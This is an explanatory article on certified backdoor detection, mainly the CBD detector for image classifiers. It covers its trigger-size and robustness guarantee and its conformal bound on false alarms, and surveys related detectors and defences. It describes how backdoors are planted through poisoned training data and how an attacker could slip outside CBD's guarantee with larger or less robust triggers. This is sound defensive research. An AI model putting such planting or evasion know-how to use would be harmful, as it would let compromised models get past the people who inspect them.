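# Certified backdoor detection: what the guarantees say and what they assume

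## What is certified backdoor detection?

Certified backdoor detection is a branch of machine-learning security that studies backdoor detectors with mathematically proven guarantees. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input carries a particular change, called the *trigger*. On every other input, the model works as its user expects. A detector examines the model, or the data around it, and raises an alarm if it finds signs of a backdoor. The detector is certified if its designers have proved both a condition on the attack under which the alarm must go off (the *detection guarantee*) and a probabilistic upper bound on the rate of false alarms.

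Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) introduced CBD, which they call the first certified backdoor detector. It inspects trained image classifiers. Its proofs describe how the detector behaves on a class of attacks, but they do not show that any particular model is clean. A user who reads them that way will trust models that the proofs do not cover.

### A stop sign and a yellow square

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the example that most later work starts from. They trained a network to find American traffic signs in photographs and sort them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added training pictures of stop signs that had a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom, and labelled these pictures as speed-limit signs. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary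 pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the *target class*, the label the attacker wants. A classifier f has a working backdoor with trigger δ and target class t if f(δ(x)) = t for nearly every input x, where δ(x) is x with the trigger added, while f(x) is still the right label for nearly every clean x. This definition is slightly broader than the stop-sign case because the trigger must work on inputs of any class, not only stop signs. CBD and several of its predecessors deal with this broader kind of backdoor.

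Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, the better-known way to fool a classifier, because they require tampering with the model. An attacker makes an adversarial example by computing a change for one specific image, whereas a backdoor's trigger works on many images.

Ordinary testing does not reveal the tampering because a buyer will check the model's accuracy on held-out images, none of which carries the square. In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel as the trigger. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and for some of the backdoored models it fell.

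### What the defender can inspect

A defender may inspect a finished model, a training set, or a single input before a model processes it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) draw this distinction in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* ("Trojan" is another word for backdoor). It matters because the defender has access to different things in each case.

A company that trains its own model on outside data can inspect the whole training set, including any planted samples, as well as the trained network. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) addresses this case. Its method needs no separate clean data, but it does not help against an attacker who edits a trained model's weights directly without changing the training data.

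*Sample detection* is deciding whether a single training sample or test input carries a trigger. The operator of a deployed model can check each input as it arrives to decide whether to trust the output. The operator has the model and usually some clean samples for comparison.

*Model detection* asks whether a finished model contains a backdoor. The defender has the model, or at least permission to query it, and typically a small set of clean inputs, but not the training data. Xu and colleagues consider this harder than sample detection. In sample detection, any trigger is somewhere in the material being inspected, whereas here the defender has to infer a behaviour that none of the available inputs causes. The situation is common because many users download models or pay others to train them. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, a 2026 paper,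 addresses the case where a defender must check a model from an untrusted third party before deployment, without knowing what the trigger looks like.

### Detectors without guarantees

Most model detectors have test results but no proofs. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, describes one that tries to reconstruct the trigger. If a small sticker sends every image to "speed limit", then a small change is enough to move any image into that class, while moving every image into an untampered class should take a much larger change. For each class, the method searches for the smallest patch that pushes more than 99% of clean images into it. A class is the suspected target if a standard outlier test finds its patch abnormally small. The method separated all six backdoored models in the paper's tests from the matching clean ones, but it also flagged 23 untampered classes in a face recogniser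 with 1,283 classes.

The shortcut argument assumes that the trigger is small and works on inputs from any class, and that most classes are untampered. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, notes that the method reportedly works less well on larger triggers. It can also find triggers that are not there. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), the "trigger" that Neural Cleanse reconstructed on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, looked like an aeroplane, and adding it made the classifier answer "airplane". Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) point to backdoors that have no trigger to reconstruct and misclassify one or a few chosen samples.

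Xu and colleagues' Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) instead learns from examples. They trained 2,048 clean models and 2,048 backdoored ones, with triggers drawn at random from a broad family of patches and overlays. They fed every model the same ten inputs and trained a classifier to tell from the outputs alone which models had backdoors. The detector's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one) averaged above 97% across their datasets and attacks. They acknowledge that their family of triggers does not include every kind, but report good results on some attacks from outside it.

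MNTD did less well in a later test by Xiang and colleagues, who ran it against three types of trigger, with 20 backdoored models for each type on each dataset. They set its threshold so that it flagged 5% of clean models. On CIFAR-10, with the network architecture from the MNTD paper, it caught 90%, 100% and 75% of the backdoored models for the three trigger types. On a set of German traffic signs, with another architecture, it caught 20%, 0% and 0%. These results call for some caution because Xiang and colleagues were comparing MNTD with their own method, though one of them, Li, also co-wrote the MNTD paper.

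Such test scores are decent evidence about attacks that resemble the ones in the test. But a test score is an average over attacks the tester thought of, and the attacker chooses later, quite possibly with access to the published detector. However many squares and overlays the tester tries, the results put no bound on how the detector performs against a new type of trigger. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives this cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders as the reason for seeking proofs.

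The gap has not closed since. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that even the top detectors in TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, have been shown to work mainly on backdoors introduced through poisoned data. The programme's challenges have not extensively tested them on backdoors built into a model's architecture or inserted by a compiler.

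### Why one guarantee is not enough

Two rates describe how well a detector works. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the probability that it flags a clean model or a clean sample. For the TPR, Xiang and colleagues count an attack as detected only if the detector also names the right target class.

A proof about only the TPR or only the FPR is of very little use, because either rate is trivial to perfect if the other does not matter. A detector that always raises the alarm catches every backdoor, which is the strongest detection guarantee possible, but it is useless because it also flags every clean model. A detector that never raises the alarm has an FPR of zero and catches nothing. A detector that ignores the model and raises the alarm at random 5% of the time provably has an FPR of exactly 5%, but its TPR is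 also 5%.

Defenders usually control the FPR with a statistical test. The detector gives the model a score, with higher scores being more suspicious. The *p-value* is the probability that a clean model would score at least as high. The defender chooses a *significance level* α in advance, commonly 0.05, and raises the alarm if the p-value is at or below α. If the p-values are accurate, at most 5% of clean models will set off the alarm when α is 0.05. The p-values are accurate only if the defender knows how clean models score. In practice, the defender learns this from a limited sample of clean models, and conformal calibration ranks the new model's score against theirs.

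The probability that a flagged model is clean depends on how common backdoors are, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the model has a 3% chance of being clean. Suppose that 10 models out of 1,000 have backdoors and that a detector with a false positive rate of 5% catches all ten. It will also flag about 50 of the 990 clean models, so about five in six alarms will be false.

A false positive rate (FPR) estimated only by counting false alarms can be unreliable. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that looks for backdoors in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a language model's weights. In a run with 50 suspect models, it flagged every backdoored model and none of six clean ones. But if the six are independent draws, a detector with a true FPR of 39% would still raise no false alarms on them about one time in twenty. For one of the model families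 in the paper, the threshold depends on a single clean model.

The bound on false alarms is the easier of the two guarantees to get. *IDEA* (2026) introduces a detector for triggers in the inputs of AI agents that operate graphical interfaces. It compares seven detectors and finds that only its own came with a finite-sample bound on the false positive rate when published. In the experiments, however, the others have the same bound, because the experimenters set every threshold by the same calibration on clean samples. Almost any detection score can be calibrated this way, since clean samples are easy to get.

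Bounding the misses in the same way requires samples of the attack. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) bounds them this way for poisoned training samples. It starts by assuming that a sample is poisoned and calibrates on a reference set of samples believed to be poisoned, so its significance level caps the share of poisoned samples that pass as clean. Someone who has just downloaded a model has no poisoned samples to calibrate on. Their detection guarantee has to come from an argument that connects properties of the trigger to the detector's score, whatever the trigger looks like, and that connection is the new part of CBD.

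### Certified robustness to backdoors

The phrase "certified defence" more often refers to something else, namely training a model in such a way that triggers provably fail. No alarm is involved. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, make many copies of the training set, add random noise to each, train one classifier per copy and combine their outputs. They prove that the combined prediction on an input, with or without a trigger, is the same as if the training data had contained no trigger patterns, provided that

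√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²) < R.

Here δᵢ is the change the attacker made to the i-th of r poisoned training samples, ‖δᵢ‖ is its size, and R is the radius up to which the proof holds. R limits all the changes together, so if the attacker changes 100 samples by the same amount, each change has to be smaller than R/10.

*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) splits the training set into separate parts, trains a network on each, and applies existing methods for certifying networks against altered test inputs. *BagFlip* gives certificates both for attacks that use a trigger at test time and for attacks that only poison the training data. These methods protect predictions, but the defender has to run the training, so they can't help the user of a model that someone else has already trained. *Backdoor Learning* (2020), a survey, reports that certified defences are generally weaker in practice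 than uncertified ones.

Xiang and colleagues hope that the two kinds of certificate will one day together cover all attacks, with every backdoor either strong enough to be detectable or weak enough to fail in training. That is still some way off, because a large trigger can exceed the size limits in both RAB's and CBD's proofs. Combining the certificates would also require a defender who controls training, while CBD is meant for defenders who don't.

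### The setting of CBD

CBD assumes that the attacker fully controls training, including the data, the procedure and the resulting weights. Xiang and colleagues assume nothing about how the trigger got into the model, so the proof can in principle extend to future attacks. They restrict the attacker to one trigger and one target class because they consider backdoors with several triggers or target classes hard to detect even when no proof is required.

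The defender has the model, knows its architecture, and holds a small set of clean, labelled samples. The main experiments used 5,000 images for three of the datasets and 10,000 for the fourth. The defender doesn't have the model's training data or any input that carries the trigger. The defender also lacks an accurate clean model for the same task, since anyone who had one would use it instead of the suspect model. But the defender can train some less accurate models on the small clean set, and their scores give an idea of how clean models behave.

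CBD's detection guarantee roughly covers triggers that are small and that keep working when random noise is added to the input. The defender cannot check the exact condition directly on a given model, because it depends on the trigger and the target class, and the defender knows neither. If the alarm does not go off and the proof's assumptions hold, the defender can conclude only that the model contains no backdoor that meets the condition. The model may well contain another kind. Xiang and colleagues report that CBD cannot detect WaNet, an attack whose subtle trigger differs from one image to the next, and there are theoretical results against any detector meant to catch every backdoor. An alarm does not prove that a model has a backdoor either, because the bound on false positives allows some clean models to set it off.

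## When is a backdoor guaranteed to be detected?

A backdoored model misclassifies images that carry the trigger, but the defender has no such images. CBD instead uses noisy copies of clean images. If the trigger is small, so that the triggered image δ(x) lies close to the clean image x, and it still works on noisy images, then the model assigns the target class to most of the images around δ(x). Many of these also lie around x, so noisy copies of x fall into the target class unusually often, and the defender can count them without knowing the trigger.

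### CBD's score

Xiang and colleagues turn this idea into one number per model, the *local dominant probability* (LDP). The defender picks one clean image from each of the K classes, making sure that the model classifies each of them correctly. The defender then makes many noisy copies of each image by adding Gaussian noise, which means adding to every pixel value an independent random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The experiments used 1,024 copies per image. For each image x_k, the share of copies that the model puts into class j estimates the probability

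p_j(x_k) = P(f(x_k + ε) = j),

where ε is the noise. This gives K lists of K probabilities. The defender averages the lists and takes the largest entry of the average as the score:

s = max over j of (1/K) · (p_j(x_1) + … + p_j(x_K)).

Taking one image from each class gives each class equal weight. If the noise never changes the model's prediction, each class gets one image's worth of probability, so every entry of the average is 1/K. The score can't be lower than that, because the K entries sum to 1. Xiang and colleagues found that using more images per class made little difference.

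Take a model with four classes. A clean model whose answers the noise never changes scores 0.25. Now suppose the model has a backdoor with target class 4, and that noisy copies of the other three images fall into class 4 with probability 0.4:

| Image | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
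| Average | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The score is 0.55. Each of the first three images is still more likely to get its correct class than class 4. The backdoor shows up in the score because the same wrong class becomes more likely for all three. Ordinary confusions, such as cats with dogs and lorries with cars, add to different entries of the average, so they raise the largest entry much less.

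### How much noise to add

If σ is very small, nearly every noisy copy keeps the class of its original, and the score stays near 1/K whether or not the model has a backdoor. If σ is very large, the noise hides what is in the pictures, and even a clean model may put most of the copies into a single class, so its score can also approach 1. A useful σ lies between these extremes, and the right value depends on the dataset.

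Xiang and colleagues choose σ using *shadow models*, the less accurate clean models that the defender trains on the small clean set. They start with a σ so small that the shadow models still classify the noisy copies correctly. They then raise it until the average probability of the correct class, across all shadow models and their images, drops below a small number ψ. With ψ = 0.1, this gave σ = 1.15 for GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes), 0.39 for SVHN (the ten digits, cut from house numbers in Google Street View) and 1.14 for CIFAR-10. Other values of ψ below 0.2 gave similar detection results. The procedure uses no backdoored models, so a real defender could follow it.

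These noise levels are high. A CIFAR-10 image is 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each of three colours in 32 × 32 pixels. Noise with σ = 1.14 moves such an image by a total distance of about 63, whereas the triggers in the main certification experiment moved it by at most 0.75. With ten classes, a model that ignored the image altogether would give the correct class an average probability of 0.1. The noisy copies are "near" x only in a loose sense. Xiang and colleagues warn that if σ is too large, the score is no longer local, despite its name.

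The heavy noise probably explains why real clean models score well above 1/K. On SVHN, where 1/K is 0.1, 20 clean models averaged 0.445. Xiang and colleagues trained these models to test another possible cause of high scores, class imbalance. An attacker who poisons a training set usually adds images to the target class, so the extra images alone might cause a high score. They compared the 20 models, trained on 3,000 images per class, with 20 clean models whose training data had 4,400 additional images in one randomly chosen class. The second group averaged 0.429, so the imbalance did not seem to raise the score. But the standard deviation within each group was about 0.12, and with only 20 models per group, they could have missed an increase of around 0.06.

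### The condition

The guarantee depends on two properties of the attack and one number that the defender sets.

The first property is the trigger's size. For one image, this is the Euclidean length ‖δ(x) − x‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Δ is the largest size over the K images the defender used for the score.

The second property is *trigger robustness*, the probability that an image carrying the trigger still gets the target class after noise is added: P(f(δ(x) + ε) = t). Its lowest value over the same K images is π.

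The defender sets the alarm threshold s* using the scores of the shadow models. CBD raises the alarm if the inspected model's score is above s*.

The condition also uses the normal distribution function. Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. Theorem 4.1 in the CBD paper is that the alarm must go off if

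Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(1 − s*) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)).

Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the right-hand side equals σ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s*)). The size of the trigger, in units of σ, therefore has to be smaller than the gap between the trigger's robustness and the alarm threshold after applying Φ⁻¹ to both.

### Why the condition is enough

The attacker has arranged how the model behaves around δ(x). The proof uses this behavior to derive how the model must behave around x, which the defender can measure.

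For an image x, let r = δ(x) − x be the change that the trigger makes. The noisy copies of δ(x) form a cloud centred on δ(x), and the model assigns at least a share π of this cloud to class t. The noisy copies of x form a cloud of the same shape centred on x. The shape of the region that a neural network assigns to class t is unknown, so the proof uses the worst case to find how much of the cloud around x must also be in class t.

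With Gaussian noise, of all the regions for class t that contain a share π of the cloud around δ(x), the one that contains the least of the cloud around x is everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to r, on the side r points toward. This is because the best points to include are common in the cloud around δ(x) and rare in the cloud around x. At a point z, the density around x divided by the density around δ(x) is a constant times exp(−r·z/σ²). This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of r, and it shrinks as z moves that way. Any other region with the same share of the cloud around δ(x) replaces some points beyond the boundary with points on the near side, where the ratio is higher, so it contains more of the cloud around x.

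This is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to decide which of two distributions a sample came from. Xiang and colleagues took the version for two shifted Gaussian distributions from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). This version holds for any classifier because the worst case allows for every possible shape of the region, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's architecture or on how the attacker planted the backdoor.

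The rest is a calculation in one dimension, along the direction of r, with distances measured in units of σ. For the far side of the boundary to hold a share π of the cloud around δ(x), the boundary has to lie a distance Φ⁻¹(π) before the centre of that cloud. The centre of the cloud around x is ‖r‖/σ further back. The share of the cloud around x that lies beyond the boundary is therefore Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − ‖r‖/σ), and since this is the worst case,

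P(f(x + ε) = t) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − ‖r‖/σ).

If π = 0.9 and the trigger's size equals σ, the right-hand side is Φ(1.28 − 1) = 0.61, so the model must assign the target class to noisy copies of the clean image at least 61% of the time. More generally, Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability can change by at most 1/σ for each unit of distance. Cohen and colleagues mention this result, and others published it soon afterwards.

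The inequality holds for each of the K images. The trigger's size is at most Δ for all of them, so the average probability of class t is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ). The score is the largest entry of the average, so it can't be smaller than the entry for class t. The alarm goes off if the score exceeds s*, and this is certain if

Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ) > s*.

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides and solving for Δ gives the condition in the theorem.

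At the noise levels CBD uses, a backdoor with a robust trigger almost inevitably also has a strong effect on how the model classifies noisy images without the trigger. If σ = 1.14 and the trigger has size 0.75, the same geometry shows that, for any classifier, the probability of any class can differ by at most about 0.26 between noisy copies with the trigger and noisy copies without it. If the trigger's robustness is also 0.9, noisy clean images get the target class at least 73% of the time. So robustness under this much noise is largely a bias of the model towards the target class on very noisy images, with or without the trigger, and the score measures that bias directly.

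The theorem guarantees that CBD will raise an alarm, but not always that it will identify the right target class. Another class could have a larger entry in the average. Because the entries sum to 1, the theorem rules this out only if the proved minimum for the target class is above one half.

### Where the proof gives ground

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so CBD can catch attacks that the theorem doesn't cover. In the four-class example, the target class had a probability of 0.4 on each of the three non-target images, which is the minimum for a trigger with π = 0.9 and a size of 1.53σ. The theorem also uses 0.4 for the target class's own image, although the actual probability there is 1. It therefore guarantees a score of only 0.4, while the actual score is 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, CBD would detect the attack even though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

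The guarantee is also weaker because π is the lowest robustness among the K images. Suppose a model has ten classes, σ = 1, and a trigger of size 1 whose robustness is 0.9 on nine of the images and 0.5 on the tenth. Then π = 0.5, and the theorem guarantees only a score of at least 0.16. But applying the inequality to each image separately gives at least 0.61 for nine of them and 0.16 for the tenth, so their average is at least 0.57. The attack loses its certificate because the trigger works poorly on one image, even though the same lemma proves that the score is high. This is more likely on datasets with many classes, where the minimum is taken over more images. Keeping a separate size and robustness for each image would give a guarantee at least as strong, but the condition would then involve 2K numbers instead of two and be much harder to picture.

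### Which attacks are covered

With σ = 1, the theorem covers triggers up to the following sizes:

| | π = 0.5 | π = 0.7 | π = 0.9 | π = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s* = 0.3 | 0.52 | 1.05 | 1.81 | 2.85 |
| s* = 0.6 | none | 0.27 | 1.03 | 2.07 |

For example, if π = 0.9 and s* = 0.3, the limit is Φ⁻¹(0.9) − Φ⁻¹(0.3) ≈ 1.81. Raising the threshold s* to 0.6 lowers the limit to 1.03. The sizes in the table scale with σ, so with the σ of 0.39 that Xiang and colleagues chose for SVHN, the limit of 1.81 becomes 0.70. This comparison is rough because changing σ also changes π and s*.

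The entry is "none" because the right-hand side of the condition is positive only if π is greater than s*. A trigger whose robustness is at or below the alarm threshold therefore gets no guarantee, however small the trigger is. Making the trigger smaller brings δ(x) closer to x and raises the guaranteed score towards π, but never above it. On SVHN, ordinary clean models averaged about 0.44 and shadow models tend to score higher, so detection probably can't be guaranteed there for a trigger that works on only half of the noisy images.

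Cohen and colleagues calculate that a change of size 1 could alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, a hundred pixels by 25 levels each, or a thousand pixels by 8. A faint trigger can therefore cover the whole image and still count as small, while a tiny but vivid sticker can be too large. Turning a 2 × 2 patch from black to white in all three colours is a change of size 3.46, which is larger than every entry in the table. The square patches from the BadNets experiments are triggers of this kind. Xiang and colleagues list large patch triggers as a limitation of CBD, because it detects many more of them than it certifies.

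Higher-resolution images don't necessarily help. As Cohen and colleagues observe, a larger image tolerates more noise before its content becomes unrecognisable, so the defender can use a larger σ. But at twice the resolution, the same sticker covers four times as many pixels, which doubles its ℓ2 norm. If σ also doubles, the two effects cancel.

### A region instead of a radius

Cohen and colleagues developed their version of the lemma for a different purpose, *randomized smoothing*, which protects a classifier against adversarial examples. The smoothed classifier answers with whichever class the original classifier gives most often to noisy copies of the input. If the most common class has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the smoothed answer provably stays the same for every change to the input smaller than the *certified radius*

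R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With only two classes, the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A). It is provably the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the two probabilities alone, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same p_A and p_B gives a different smoothed answer.

CBD uses the same geometry, but with the radius centred on the triggered image δ(x). If s* = 0.5, the condition in Theorem 4.1 becomes Δ < σΦ⁻¹(π), which is the two-class radius. When an attack meets this condition, the clean images lie within the radius around their triggered versions, so smoothing the backdoored model would make it assign clean images to the target class. For adversarial examples, a large radius helps the defender because it means the correct prediction is stable. For a backdoor, it means the attacker's target class is stable, and this stability makes the backdoor detectable.

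Randomized smoothing needs only one number for its guarantee. The user has the input and can estimate p_A and p_B from noisy copies of it, so the only unknown is the size of the attacker's change. In model detection, the defender hasn't seen the attack, so the trigger's size and robustness are both unknown. The theorem therefore describes a *certified region* in a plane, with trigger size on one axis and trigger robustness on the other. The defender can draw the region's boundary from σ and s*, but only experimenters who planted a backdoor can tell where that backdoor lies in the plane.

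The robustness needed to guarantee detection rises steeply with trigger size. With σ = 1 and s* = 0.3, it must exceed 0.59 for a trigger of size 0.75, 0.84 for size 1.5, and 0.993 for size 3. However, on GTSRB and CIFAR-10, Xiang and colleagues found that larger triggers sometimes had a higher minimum robustness, which brought some of them back into the region where detection is guaranteed. They suggest that the network learns a faint trigger less firmly because the trigger has to compete with the image's genuine features during training.

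A certified radius covers adversarial changes that are too small to do harm, whereas CBD's region contains the small triggers that work most reliably. Unlike CBD's guarantee, the one for *RPP* (2026), a method for finding individual poisoned samples, applies to triggers *above* a certain size.

An attacker who knows about CBD can leave the region where detection is guaranteed by making the trigger larger or less robust. Xiang and colleagues argue that neither is attractive, because people will notice a large trigger and a fragile one will fail in practice. This is only partly convincing, because Euclidean size is a poor measure of what people notice. Rotating a picture slightly can change many pixel values without looking suspicious, and a Post-it note on a stop sign is large in this sense but easy to ignore. Xiang and colleagues leave rotations and other large triggers to future work. As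 for fragile triggers, a useful trigger has to survive blur, compression and camera noise, but CBD's noise, with a σ of 1.14 on pixel values between 0 and 1, is far harsher than any of these. A trigger could therefore work reliably under everyday conditions and still have too little robustness at CBD's noise level for the guarantee to apply.

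## How is the false positive rate bounded?

With a lower alarm threshold s*, Theorem 4.1 covers more attacks, but more clean models also trigger the alarm. CBD computes s* from the shadow models' scores using *conformal prediction*, a family of statistical methods that assume very little about the scores.

### Ranking a new score among old ones

Suppose a defender has the scores of N clean models (the calibration set) and wants to test one more model. The conformal method uses only the order of the scores. If the new model is also clean and comes from the same source as the calibration models, its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 ranks, so it is the highest with probability 1/(N + 1). With 19 calibration scores, a clean model has the highest score one time in twenty.

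The bound requires the scores to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) assumes only exchangeability, a weaker condition, for the basic result. The distribution can have any shape. A poor score misses backdoors but does not raise the FPR.

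Let g be the number of calibration scores that are at least as high as the new one. The standard conformal p-value is

p = (g + 1)/(N + 1).

The 1 in the numerator counts the new model itself, since it is one of the N + 1 models in the ranking. Leaving ties aside, a clean model gets p ≤ α exactly when it has one of the top ⌊α(N + 1)⌋ ranks, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This happens with probability ⌊α(N + 1)⌋/(N + 1), which is never more than α. With N = 100 and α = 0.05, the probability is 5/101, or 4.95%, which is slightly below 5% because of the rounding. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that this gap disappears when α(N + 1) is a whole number, for example with 19 or 99 calibration scores.

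With N calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so with fewer than 19 scores no model can be flagged at the 0.05 level. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) reports the same limit on image data. At a target FPR of 1%, a detector calibrated on at most 50 clean samples found no outliers, because the p-value could not fall below 1/51, or about 2%.

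### The average rate and the rate in hand

The 4.95% figure is an average over the random choice of both the clean model being inspected and the clean models in the calibration set. But a defender usually draws one calibration set and uses it for every inspection. If its top scores happen to be low, the threshold is too low every time. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes the average guarantee as one for many researchers who each have their own calibration data. Any one of them can learn little from it about how their own detector will perform.

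The FPR therefore varies randomly with the calibration set. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the FPR of the standard test follows a Beta(ℓ, N + 1 − ℓ) distribution with ℓ = ⌊α(N + 1)⌋, a result that Bates and colleagues credit to Vovk. A Beta(a, b) distribution covers values between 0 and 1, has mean a/(a + b), and narrows around that mean as a + b grows. For N = 100 and α = 0.05, the distribution is Beta(5, 96). Its mean is 4.95%, but 44% of calibration sets give an FPR above 5%, and one in twenty gives an FPR above 8.9%.

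Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured this spread on a classifier for images of colon tissue. The classifier gives a set of possible labels, calibrated to include the right one at least 90% of the time, so leaving out the right label corresponds to a false alarm. With calibration sets of 10 images, the right label was included more than 90% of the time on average, as the theory guarantees, but less than 85% of the time for 19% of the calibration sets. This shortfall disappeared with calibration sets of 200 images.

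A defender can get a promise about the calibration set in hand by choosing a stricter threshold. Vovk's simplest version is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the FPR is at most

α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

For N = 100, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 17.2%, almost twice the exact figure of 8.9%, but it shows that halving the excess over α takes four times as many calibration scores. The exact calculation is more useful for picking a threshold. With 100 clean scores, an alarm that goes off only above the second-highest score has an FPR of at most 5% for at least 95% of calibration sets. With fewer than 59 clean scores, even the highest score is too low a threshold to guarantee this.

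Tests with a small α need still more calibration data, because the relative spread of the FPR is roughly proportional to 1/√(Nα). Bates and colleagues note that a test at α = 0.01 may well have an FPR above 1.5% even with 1,600 calibration scores. They also construct adjusted p-values that are valid at every α at once for a chosen share of calibration sets. The adjustment raises the p-values, so the test loses some detections. With 1,000 calibration scores and a chosen share of 90%, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038.

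### CBD's p-value

CBD departs from the standard recipe because its calibration scores come from shadow models. The defender trains these on little data, and Xiang and colleagues warn that their scores can vary widely, with a long tail of very high values. A few extreme shadow models could push the threshold so high that backdoored models stay below it. CBD therefore has an optional adjustment that treats the m largest shadow scores as outliers and discards them. With g now counting the shadow scores at least as high as the inspected model's score, the adjusted p-value simplifies to

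q = max(0, g − m)/(N − m + 1),

and CBD raises the alarm if q ≤ α.

With m = 0, this is g/(N + 1), the standard p-value without the 1 added to the numerator for the inspected model. CBD's p-value is therefore zero whenever at most m shadow models score as high as the inspected model, and the alarm then goes off at any significance level, even α = 0. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) criticises the same omission in permutation tests, which compare a result with the results from randomly reshuffled data. Leaving out the 1 in those tests understates p-values by about one over the number of reshuffles and often raises the false positive rate.

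For N = 100 and m = 0, the omission shifts the threshold from the 96th smallest shadow score to the 95th. In general, q ≤ α holds if g is at most m + l, where l = ⌊α(N − m + 1)⌋. At least N − m − l shadow scores then lie below the inspected model's score, so the threshold s* in Theorem 4.1 is the (N − m − l)-th smallest shadow score.

### Deriving the bound

Theorem 4.2 in the CBD paper has two premises. The N shadow scores must be independent draws from one continuous distribution F. And F must *stochastically dominate* the score distribution of the clean models that the defender will inspect, which means that a shadow model exceeds any given threshold at least as often as one of those clean models does. If both hold, then for every number z,

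P(FPR ≤ z) ≥ P(B ≤ z), where B follows a Beta(m + l + 1, N − m − l) distribution.

The FPR here is the rate given the calibration set in hand.

The proof is easiest to follow if clean models' scores have the same distribution as shadow models' scores. For each shadow score s, let u = 1 − F(s), the probability that a new shadow model scores higher than s. These N values of u are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of F. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the Beta distribution appears because only the ranks of the scores matter, so we can assume the scores are uniform.

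The threshold s* is the (m + l + 1)-th highest shadow score, and the FPR is the probability that a clean model exceeds it. The highest score has the smallest u, so the FPR is the (m + l + 1)-th smallest of N uniform random numbers. It is at most z exactly when at least m + l + 1 of those numbers are at most z. Each of them is at most z with probability z, independently of the others, so

P(FPR ≤ z) = Σ C(N, j) zʲ (1 − z)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed from j = m + l + 1 to N,

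where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from N. This sum is the cumulative distribution function of Beta(m + l + 1, N − m − l).

N random points cut the interval from 0 to 1 into N + 1 gaps, each with an average length of 1/(N + 1). The point that gives the FPR has m + l + 1 gaps to its left, so the mean FPR is (m + l + 1)/(N + 1).

Dominance then extends the result to clean models that score lower than shadow models, because they exceed s* no more often. Whether real clean models do score lower has to be tested by experiment. The defender trains all the shadow models on random subsets of one clean set, so their scores are independent only once that set is fixed. F therefore has to be the score distribution that this particular set produces, and that F has to dominate the score distribution of clean models.

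### The price of discarding scores

For N = 100 and α = 0.05, the bound works out as follows:

| m | Threshold s* | Distribution of the bound | Mean | 95% point | Limit for large N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95th smallest score | Beta(6, 95) | 5.9% | 10.2% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 86th smallest score | Beta(15, 86) | 14.9% | 21.0% | 14.5% |
| 20 | 76th smallest score | Beta(25, 76) | 24.8% | 32.1% | 24.0% |

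The mean bounds the average FPR over calibration sets. The FPR stays below the 95% point for at least 95% of calibration sets. Even with m = 0, the mean bound is slightly above α because of the missing 1. With m = 20, the bound is about five times the nominal significance level of 5%.

Corollary 4.3 gives the limit in the last column. If N grows while m/N stays fixed, the bound settles at

α + (1 − α)m/N.

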